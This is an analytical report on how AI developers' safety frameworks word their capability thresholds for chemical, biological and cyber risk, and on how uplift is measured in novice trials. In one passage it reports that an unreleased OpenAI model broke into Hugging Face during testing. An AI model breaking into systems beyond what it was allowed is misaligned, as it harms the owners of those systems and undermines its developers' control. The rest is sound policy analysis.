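# Undefined and Qualitative Terms in the Capability Thresholds of AI Safety Frameworks

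## What is a capability threshold, and why does its wording matter?

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The frameworks most often cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself.

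Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do, or help a person do, and developers usually write it before any of their models meets it. When a model does meet it, the framework calls for stronger safeguards or further analysis. Most thresholds are sentences containing words like "significantly" or "novice" rather than numbers, and the company that wrote the threshold also decides whether its own model has crossed it. This formal decision is called a determination.

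### If a model can do this, then do that

Capability thresholds follow the rule that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credits the idea to, among others, the UK government, the researchers Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, and METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities.

One reason to make a commitment conditional is to avoid unnecessary expense. Karnofsky's example commitment, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), aims to stop AI from spreading expertise in weapons of mass destruction without imposing difficult and costly measures on models that pose no such risk. The other reason is that a company can commit to measures early and pay for them only when they are needed. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, described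 the original problem as how to deal with risks that do not exist when the policy is written but could emerge quickly.

A company's obligations depend on which threshold a model reaches. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High in biology needs tighter security controls, and it needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it outside the company. If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

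Deciding that a model may have reached a capability threshold can disrupt a company's work. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), put its largest training run on hold, and required a kind of monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing load. The threshold was only part of the reason, since one of OpenAI's unreleased models had also broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI determined that Astra meets the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

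### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and promised to pause the scaling of its models whenever their abilities outpaced its safeguards. It acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect because the top biosafety levels include specific pathogens that exist today, whereas the higher ASLs concern systems that nobody has built. Much of the difficulty with wording arises because companies have to describe dangerous systems that they cannot yet examine.

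OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The company called its estimates of the risk levels "speculative" and expected later research to refine them. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish such policies, and four more joined afterwards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and nine of those frameworks contained capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for risk tiers that are "measurable".

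### Why describe capabilities at all?

Developers could have avoided most wording problems by basing their thresholds on compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure and leaves little to interpret. However, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, explains that it is a poor measure of danger. Better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computation than people expected, and a huge model may have only harmless abilities. The Forum would use compute at most as a first filter.

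A risk threshold directly limits estimated harm, expressed as a probability combined with a magnitude. Aviation regulators, for example, cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, using data from decades of flights and well-understood failures. AI developers have no comparable record, so for now nobody could check a model against a precise risk threshold.

Capability thresholds are more closely tied to harm than compute thresholds are, and easier to test than risk thresholds. The Forum calls them an effective compromise, which seems fair, but unlike the other two, they require someone to describe a capability in words and someone to interpret that description. The Forum lists how to determine that a threshold has been crossed among its open questions.

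A developer can narrow the gap with an operational definition, which states what an observer would see or measure if a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's first policy defined one threshold this way but not another. For autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, the threshold was a 50% aggregate success rate on tasks listed in an appendix. For misuse, it was whether access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe. Anyone with the task list could check whether a model met the replication threshold, but applying the misuse threshold requires judging what counts as substantial.

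### One sentence in five parts

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is a useful example because it is more carefully worded than many. It has five parts: who gets help, how much help, compared with what, to do what, and with what result.

| Part | OpenAI's wording | What the text settles |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Defined, in terms that themselves need reading |
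| Degree of help | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Left open |
| Baseline | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | A fixed date, but no list of tools |
| Task | to "create known biological or chemical threats" | Novel agents fall outside; the point at which creation is complete stays open |
| Resulting harm | More likely and more frequent terror attacks by non-state actors | Severe harm has a definition; the size of the increase is open |

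OpenAI's table puts the harm in a separate column, beside the threshold sentence. On its own, that sentence would cover help with any known chemical threat, including a crude one that could hurt a handful of people. The framework's definition of severe harm seems to narrow it to weapons that could kill or gravely injure thousands.

"Novice" is an actor term, a word for who is being helped, and its history shows the difference between defining a term and illustrating it. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework did not use the word. It referred to anyone with basic training in a relevant field and gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example. The 2025 version defined "novice" in roughly the same way but dropped the example. The definition is tidier, but the example was arguably more useful to someone designing a test, who could have recruited students from such a course.

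The baseline is the set of tools and knowledge a person is assumed to have without the model, and uplift is the increase over that baseline. OpenAI uses 2021 as its baseline year, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If the baseline instead included last year's chatbot, each new model might add too little to count as meaningful, while the total uplift could still grow very large. In 2023, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline because of a related worry. It said it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which every developer excuses its own model by pointing to somebody else's.

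The task is mostly the clearest part of the threshold, although "create" could mean producing a vial in a laboratory or a weapon ready for use. OpenAI's tests, as the framework describes them, cover five stages from ideation to release, so in practice the company examines more than the word "create" strictly requires.

The remaining term, "meaningful", sets how much help is enough. "Counterfactual" excludes help the novice could have had anyway, but the Preparedness Framework gives no quantity or example for "meaningful". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, repeats the threshold almost word for word as the second of three tiers and adds examples. At that tier, the model gives accurate, detailed information, much like a conversation with a subject expert. The information is of a kind that a non-specialist would struggle to find on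 the open internet, and is good enough for successful troubleshooting.

### Undefined, vague, ambiguous

Critics and defenders of the frameworks tend to use these words loosely, and they name different faults.

A term is undefined when the text gives no meaning for it, which need not be a problem. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to "zero-day exploits" without an explanation, but security specialists will all take this to mean attacks on flaws that the people responsible for the software do not yet know about. "Meaningful" is also undefined, and it has no specialist usage that would settle its meaning.

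A vague term has borderline cases, and a definition may not remove them. OpenAI defines "novice" in terms of a basic relevant background. A person with a biology degree plainly has that background, and a person who never studied any science plainly lacks it. Even a close reading of the definition doesn't settle whether someone who took a single chemistry course ten years ago has it.

A term is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. In 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that the language needed clarifying. Anthropic (2026) explained in the policy's change log that the phrase could have meant doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. Productivity could easily double without doubling the rate of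 progress, because researchers might write code twice as fast and still wait just as long for their training runs to finish. In version 3.1, five weeks later, Anthropic settled on overall capabilities.

An author can remove an ambiguity with almost no effort by choosing one reading, as Anthropic did. Adding examples or numbers can only reduce vagueness, because each one settles some cases but leaves a smaller set in doubt. A number may also measure the wrong thing.

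### Clear cases, and the space between them

Vague words are often usable. "Tall" has no exact boundary, but people have no trouble agreeing that a basketball centre is tall and a jockey is not. Capability thresholds also have easy cases. Anthropic gave a language model from 2018 and a system trained only to play chess as examples of models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum's example of a system above the threshold is one that provides clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Each of these systems would stay on the same side of the threshold under any plausible reading of "meaningful".

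The wording hardly mattered while real models posed little danger. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would be.

Even the examples that illustrate a threshold become unclear for models close to it. The lower tier of OpenAI's governance framework includes a model that troubleshoots common failures unprompted and gives step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. The tier above includes a model that enables "accurate and successful troubleshooting". A model that reliably fixes common faults in a procedure, and occasionally an unusual one, fits both descriptions reasonably well.

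Two people could accept the same test results for such a model and still disagree, in good faith, about whether it has crossed the threshold. The model answers written questions about laboratory work as well as specialists do, but no trial has shown a novice completing the real procedure with its help. One reader emphasizes "meaningful assistance" and concludes that safeguards are due, because expert-level advice on demand is far more than a novice had in 2021. The other emphasizes "enables them to create" and concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold, because nobody has shown that a novice who would have failed without it now succeeds.

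Anthropic described a similar position in February 2026. It wrote that its models had come to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. It called its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Better wording would fix the part of this ambiguity that is vagueness, in the sense above, but not the part that comes from a lack of evidence.

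Both companies have tended to be cautious when faced with such doubts. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, and Anthropic reports applying its own safeguards on the same basis. This is sensible, and it makes decisions depend somewhat less on the meaning of words like "meaningful". But someone must still decide how much confidence "ruling out" requires. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that ruling out its AI research threshold for its latest model had required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

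Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use this as public evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act too. But the evidence is poor when the company treats a threshold as crossed only as a precaution. Anthropic acknowledged that its uncertainty about whether its models had passed the thresholds left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

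## Which terms do current frameworks define, and which do they leave open?

OpenAI's framework defines who counts as a novice and which year's tools a novice already has, but not how much help is "meaningful". Other developers leave different terms undefined, and these terms change because most companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its fifth version of the year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) moved to version 3.1 in April, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of a document that previously had another name. All three companies were using older versions when METR surveyed the field in December 2025.

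OpenAI's thresholds are the oldest of the four. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) dated most of the Preparedness Framework to 2023, though the biology thresholds took their present wording in April 2025. OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026, aiming to unify safeguards across training and deployment and to better reflect the abilities of future models, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It did not promise in the announcement to define the existing terms. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged its Astra model against the existing thresholds. At the end of September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments about the risks of a training run.

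### Thresholds for known weapons, side by side

Each of the four companies has a threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons, short of inventing new ones. In the table, a term is "defined" if the company gives a meaning or a fixed value, "illustrated" if it gives only examples, and "left open" if it gives none of these in the threshold or in the passages that explain it. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

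| Developer and threshold | Actor | Degree of help | Baseline | Task | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Illustrated: "e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees" | Left open: "significantly help" | Left open: none given | Left open: "create/obtain and deploy" | Illustrated: a footnote on "catastrophic risk" mentions "existential threats" |
| OpenAI, High | Defined: "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Left open: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Defined: tools "available in 2021" | Left open: "create known biological or chemical threats" | Defined: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
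| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Left open: "low to medium resourced actors" | Left open: "uplift" | Defined: "a baseline without generative AI" | Left open: "reference scenarios" | Left open: "severe scale" |
| Meta, outcome CB 1 | Left open: "low and moderate skill actors" | Illustrated: comparison with "domain experts" | Defined: tools "without access to general-purpose AI" | Left open: "complex chemical or biological workflows" | Defined, without a number: "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" |

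The four frameworks differ a good deal in how much they explain. OpenAI defines three of the five parts, and Google DeepMind defines only one. Four frameworks are too few to represent the whole industry, since METR's list of twelve companies also includes Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

Current frameworks define the baseline more often than any other part of a threshold, probably because a company can do it in a few words, by naming a date or ruling out a technology. But the baselines differ. OpenAI's stops at 2021, so it excludes laboratory equipment that first went on sale in 2024, while Google DeepMind's includes that equipment because it excludes only generative AI. Meta's excludes general-purpose AI. A program that only designs new proteins can be generative without being general-purpose, in which case Meta's baseline would allow it but Google DeepMind's would not.

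Anthropic gives no baseline for non-novel weapons. For novel weapons it suggests, as an example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, though it attaches this example to a single word in the threshold. That world includes a fairly good chatbot, which the other three companies' baselines all exclude.

None of the four frameworks defines the degree of help. Meta comes closest because, where possible, it compares a model's test results with a level of performance, such as that of domain experts, that it believes would remove an existing bottleneck. But Meta's wording for the degree of help varies. In its general table of risk levels, a model is Critical if continued development could "substantially contribute" to one of its attack scenarios. Its chapter on chemical and biological risks gives the same rating to a model that could "meaningfully contribute" before full deployment. Meta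 may intend no difference, but it defines neither word, so readers can't tell.

### Tasks, and what companies hold back

No company defines the task either. This matters little for ordinary words like "create" and "deploy", but the companies use different verbs. Anthropic's "create/obtain and deploy" includes a group that buys or steals a weapon, which OpenAI's "create" does not. On a strict reading, Anthropic's wording also requires that the group be able to use the weapon, so a model that helped with production but not with any later step might stay below the threshold.

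Readers cannot work out what "reference scenarios" means from ordinary English. The phrase presumably refers to the specific scenarios Google DeepMind has worked out for each type of risk, but the framework does not include them. An outsider with all the company's test results would still not know which attack the model was supposed to help with.

Security is a decent reason for some of these omissions. Meta says it leaves out the full steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security. A detailed account of how a small group might carry out a biological attack, with the hard steps marked, would be close to a plan. Meta instead publishes examples of the abilities a model would need, including graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, PhD-level proficiency in the specialty a given threat requires, and skill at summarising technical material for non-experts.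 These examples show which abilities Meta looks for, but not how much of each is enough.

The security argument has limited scope, however. Defining "low to medium resourced" by a budget, or "severe" by a number of deaths, would hardly help an attacker.

A test can also cover less than the threshold it is meant to measure. OpenAI's threshold includes both chemical and biological threats, but the company explains in a footnote that it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both, because biological threats could do more damage. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology might meet the threshold as written without the main tests detecting it.

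### Thresholds for novel weapons

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is the most carefully explained of the thresholds. It concerns AI that can replace the scarce expertise now needed to create such weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a new agent from start to finish, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

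This wording drops the usual requirement that the model's help be "significant", which is a matter of degree. Instead, it compares the model with a person, and the model either can or can't do that person's part of the job. Judging this would still be hard, but the question is reasonably clear.

Anthropic added four footnotes to the threshold:

- The weapons in question are those that could have consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
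- A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes.
- "Otherwise" refers to a world with, for example, only the AI models of 2023.
- A "small number" of specialists means, for example, hundreds.

The note on specialists is the most useful, because many readers would have guessed that closer to five people in the world could do the work, rather than hundreds. A model would need extremely rare expertise to replace one of five specialists, but a less capable model could replace one of hundreds, so models would reach the threshold sooner.

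Anthropic gives the novel threshold much more attention than the non-novel one, which has no footnotes of its own. It revised the novel threshold as recently as May 2026. One likely reason is that less now depends on the wording of the non-novel threshold, because Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections for models above it.

OpenAI also separates its two levels by novelty. High covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, while Critical covers a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". In biology, a model can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, such as one comparable to a new "CDC Class A" agent. The CDC, the US public health agency, puts the pathogens it considers most dangerous in that group. OpenAI explains the comparison as high mortality and ease of transmission. This fits smallpox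 well but anthrax poorly, because anthrax, which is also in the group, hardly ever passes from person to person. A new agent as deadly as anthrax and no more contagious would match OpenAI's example but not its explanation.

A model also reaches Critical if, once someone connects it to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. This is closer to an operational definition than anything else in OpenAI's biology thresholds, since an observer could in principle watch a model do it, ideally using a harmless substitute.

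Meta has two further outcomes for skilled attackers, one for weapons equivalent to known high-impact agents and one for new biological weapons. In the scenario for new weapons, a group with "extensive resources" can "meaningfully accelerate" work on an agent with "significant new capabilities". Meta explains none of these phrases in its tables. Google DeepMind has no separate threshold for novel weapons, and the new CBRN level it added in April 2026 is below the existing one.

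### How bad is "severe"?

The companies describe harm as "severe", "catastrophic", "significant" or "medium-impact", and only OpenAI puts numbers on any of these terms in its main framework. In 2023 OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". The 2025 version changed "catastrophic" to "severe" and "many" to "thousands", and kept the dollar figure.

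With a numerical threshold, outsiders can rule cases out. In 1995 a Japanese cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and sending thousands to hospital, most of them with mild symptoms. This would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition unless one reads "grave injury" very broadly. OpenAI says it deliberately set the bar high so that the worst risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety measures address many lesser harms.

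OpenAI's figure of "thousands" is much less useful for assessing a weapon that nobody has used. Estimates of how many people a given agent would kill depend on the weather, the crowd, the attacker's skill and the speed of treatment, and could easily range from ten to several thousand. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether the thousands must come from one attack or could add up over many.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower bar for harm than its Preparedness Framework. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Yet the threshold for helping novices is nearly the same in both documents. If a model could help a novice make a weapon likely to kill 200 people, the harm would be of the kind the Frontier Governance Framework covers, but well short of what the Preparedness Framework calls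 severe. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, but it has not explained whether the novice threshold therefore means something different in each.

Anthropic chose not to give a figure. In a footnote, it says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not a statutory one, and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. This approach has some merit. The collapse of a government or a financial system may be catastrophic without a clear death toll, and without a fixed number, a company can't excuse a model by forecasting a total just below the cutoff.

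Anthropic's examples of "catastrophic" are far more extreme than the word's ordinary meaning. People call an earthquake or a dam failure catastrophic, but Anthropic's examples are "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which would exclude nearly every disaster in living memory.

The non-novel threshold is harder to interpret. It refers to chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". If those damages must threaten humanity or destabilise global systems, it's difficult to see how any known chemical weapon could qualify, yet the threshold explicitly includes chemical weapons. The COVID-19 comparison would raise the same difficulty, since a nerve agent does not spread from person to person. Anthropic made that comparison only for novel weapons, so the most likely reading is that it means something smaller for known ones, perhaps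 closer to the thousands in OpenAI's framework. This is a guess from context, and Anthropic could resolve the question with a short definition.

Google DeepMind's framework uses the severity of harm to separate two thresholds. The higher one, a Critical Capability Level, concerns harm "at severe scale". The lower one, a Tracked Capability Level, concerns attacks with "significant but not severe harm". Both involve the same actors and reference scenarios, so which one a model has reached depends largely on where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0 to identify the most critical threats, and version 3.1 added the lower level, but the company gives no figure or example for either "significant" or "severe".

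Google DeepMind's wording is also ambiguous. The uplift must result in "additional expected harm at severe scale", where "severe" could describe either the attack or the addition to expected harm. Expected harm normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that "severe" starts at 1,000 deaths, and that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack killing 10,000 people by 0.1 percentage points. The attack would be well above the 1,000-death line, but the addition to expected harm would be only ten deaths a year, so the model crosses the threshold only if "severe" describes the attack. That reading seems more natural, but it sets no minimum for the addition, so even a tiny increase in probability would count.

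Meta defines a catastrophic outcome as one with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects, but counts the spread of "medium-impact" weapons as one. Presumably "medium" is relative to the worst pathogens, since a weapon can be far less deadly than smallpox and still devastate a town. Without a figure or an example, though, the two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

All of these phrases leave open the probability of harm as well as its size. Anthropic refers to weapons with "serious potential" for catastrophe, and OpenAI to models that "significantly" increase the likelihood of attacks. No company gives a probability, which is understandable given how little data there is, so even OpenAI's figure of thousands of deaths only partly defines what counts as dangerous.

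### Footnotes, brackets and later documents

The frameworks mostly define actors in brackets within the threshold, as with OpenAI's novice and Anthropic's undergraduate degree. They tend to explain harm further away. OpenAI and Anthropic do so in a footnote near the beginning of the document, and Meta uses a table of criteria several pages before the outcomes. Google DeepMind defines only one part of its threshold, the baseline, in a footnote to the word "additional", so anyone who quotes the threshold without the footnote leaves out that definition.

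When OpenAI reused its High threshold in the governance document, the definition of "novice" and the 2021 baseline carried over because they were part of the sentence stating the threshold. The new document omits the footnote about thousands of deaths and gives the figure of 50 instead.

Google DeepMind added a glossary in version 3.1 of its framework. The glossary mainly defines procedural terms, such as "internal deployment", "safety case" and "residual risk assessment". It does not define "severe", "reference scenarios" or "low to medium resourced". The entry for Critical Capability Levels relies on one of these undefined terms, since it describes the levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

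Companies also explain some of their terms in reports on particular models. Meta promises to justify its risk rating in a preparedness report published in connection with each release. Anthropic requires its periodic risk reports to set out the relevant threats and discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds. Such reports can be much more concrete than a general policy because they deal with existing systems. But outsiders then learn what a word means only after the company has applied it. In the meantime, Anthropic's policy assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

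## How much help is "significant" or "meaningful"?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that its member companies' thresholds are all set at uplift that is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", so each developer has to judge how much is too much. The Forum suggested that an agreed meaning might be useful. Developers would have to agree on a measure as well as a number, because there are several ways to measure an increase, and they can give different answers about which of two models is more dangerous.

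### Points, ratios and attempts

Let p0 be the probability that a person succeeds at a task with the baseline tools, and p1 the probability that they succeed when they also have the model. Uplift can then mean the difference, p1 − p0, or the ratio, p1/p0. Suppose one model raises a novice's chance of making a difficult weapon from 1% to 3%, and another raises the chance of making a simpler weapon from 40% to 60%.

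| Measure | Difficult weapon, 1% to 3% | Simpler weapon, 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, p1 − p0 | 2 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Ratio, p1/p0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Extra successes if 100 people try | 2 | 20 |
| Rise in the chance that at least one of ten people succeeds | 17 points (9.6% to 26.3%) | 0.6 points (99.4% to 99.99%) |

The simpler weapon shows more uplift in the first and third rows, and the difficult one in the second and fourth. The fourth row matters most for a weapon that could cause a catastrophe if even one person made it. If ten people each have a 40% chance of success without the model, at least one of them will almost certainly succeed, so the model barely changes the outcome.

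The total also depends on N, the number of people who try. If N stays the same, the expected number of extra successes is N × (p1 − p0). But more people might try if they can use a model. If 100 people attempt the difficult weapon without the model and 200 do so with it, the expected number of successes rises from one to six, although each person's chance only triples. Severity matters too. With equal numbers of attempts, the model's help adds more expected deaths for the difficult weapon than for the simpler one if the difficult weapon would kill more than ten times as many people.

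People call both a tripled risk and a 20-point rise "significant", so the word's ordinary meaning doesn't determine which of these measures applies. OpenAI describes the associated harm as a significantly increased "likelihood and frequency" of attacks. Frequency depends on N, so OpenAI seems to have the expected number of attacks in mind. However, its threshold also requires help that "enables" novices to create a weapon. On a strict reading, neither example would qualify, because a model hardly enables someone who still fails 97 times in 100, and people who succeed 40% of the time without the model were arguably able to create a weapon already.

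Amazon's threshold requires "material uplift", which researchers there have tried to quantify. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) counts uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and amounts to at least 10% of the measure's range. For a probability, that means ten percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 60% would be large enough. The rule is clear enough for a critic to object that a rise from 1% to 3% would never qualify, even for a weapon that could kill millions.

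### Compared with what?

Every measure of uplift needs a value for p0, which depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. In its first framework, Meta (2025) defined uplift studies as comparisons with a control group that has existing resources, including "existing AI models".

The choice makes little difference at first but a large one later. Suppose novices have a 1% chance of making the difficult weapon with 2021 tools, and each year's new model raises that chance by two percentage points.

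| Year | Success with the newest model | Uplift over 2021 tools | Uplift over last year's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2 points, ratio 3 | 2 points, ratio 3 |
| 2 | 5% | 4 points, ratio 5 | 2 points, ratio 1.7 |
| 3 | 7% | 6 points, ratio 7 | 2 points, ratio 1.4 |
| 4 | 9% | 8 points, ratio 9 | 2 points, ratio 1.3 |

If "significant" means at least a doubling, every model crosses the threshold when the baseline is fixed at 2021. Only the first model crosses it when the baseline rises each year, even though a novice's chance of success has risen ninefold by the fourth year. If "significant" means at least five points, the third model crosses the threshold under the fixed baseline, and no model does under the rising one. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem a "shifting goalpost".

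A fixed baseline can also overstate the danger a new model adds. Imagine that in the fourth year a small company releases a model only as good as the one from the second year. Compared with 2021 tools, it multiplies success by five. But if anyone can already use the better model, the new one adds no danger unless the better model refuses to help with weapons and the new one doesn't. The Forum worries that a fixed year may become too inflexible as the world changes, and it regards the right baseline as an open question.

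The baseline can also determine which risks a framework covers. Meta originally included only "net new" outcomes, those that nobody could achieve with existing tools and resources, and said it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria. Read literally, this meant that a type of attack could drop out of the framework because an earlier AI model had already made it possible. Two months later, OpenAI drew partly on Meta's criteria but excluded frontier AI from the existing tools in its own test. Meta's second version now excludes general-purpose AI in the same way.

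### What happened when novices got help

A trial can estimate p0 from the control group, which works with the baseline tools, and p1 from the group with the model. Two trials published in February 2026 tested novices on biology tasks with models from around mid-2025, and their results look very different.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the larger of the two in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks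 that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was harmless. They were given no protocols and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models succeeded at all three (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

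The trial found some signs of a benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the control group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis they chose after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiply success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial was not fully independent of the industry, because the Frontier Model Forum helped fund it, but the funders had no authority over its design.

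The other trial took place entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of problems, from multiple-choice questions on virology to coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In the control condition, participants again had the internet but no AI. The trial was only partly randomised, since ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them.

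Zhang and colleagues summarise this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they grow faster than the chance itself. The difference is larger when success is common. In the earlier example, a rise from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5 but an odds ratio of 2.25. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the figure of 4.16 without mentioning odds. A company that set its threshold at "four times" would need to specify whether it meant the odds or the chance of success.

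The computer trial also provides a real example in which the test with the larger gain depends on how the gain is measured. The average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277 on one virology test and from 0.104 to 0.413 on a test about human pathogens. The pathogen test shows the larger gain in percentage points (31 against 23), but the virology test shows the larger ratio (5.4 against 4.0). Zhang and colleagues call the gap on the pathogen test the larger one, which is true in percentage points but not as a ratio.

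In one set of problems, models gave no advantage. The control group averaged 0.582 and the model group 0.534, a difference too small to mean much. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the models added so little. If they are right, a single well-chosen document in the baseline can remove most of a model's uplift. However, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, which makes the result harder to interpret.

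*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for work in a physical laboratory. The results of both trials are consistent with this, though the models they used are now more than a year old. The paper doesn't specify which kind of uplift a threshold should count.

### Two meanings of "significant"

Hong and colleagues found "no significant difference" in their main measure, but "significant" here has its statistical meaning, which differs from its meaning in a safety framework. A result is statistically significant when a difference that large would be surprising if the model had no effect. This depends heavily on how many people take part, which has no bearing on how dangerous the model is, so the finding does not by itself show that the model gave no significant uplift in the framework's sense.

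The two weapons in the earlier example would need trials of very different sizes. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly 95 people in each group. For a rise from 1% to 3%, it needs roughly 770. With only 77 people per group, the smaller rise would produce on average about one success in the control group and two in the model group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

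Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks were harder than they expected. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore probably have missed the effect even if models had nearly doubled the novices' success rate.

A large trial can lead to the opposite mistake. With about 38,000 people in each group, a difference between 40% and 41% would probably be statistically significant, but few people would call it a significant increase in risk. Amazon's ten-point minimum guards against this mistake, but requiring statistical significance as well means that a company with a small trial could easily conclude that its model provides no material uplift when the trial was too small to detect it.

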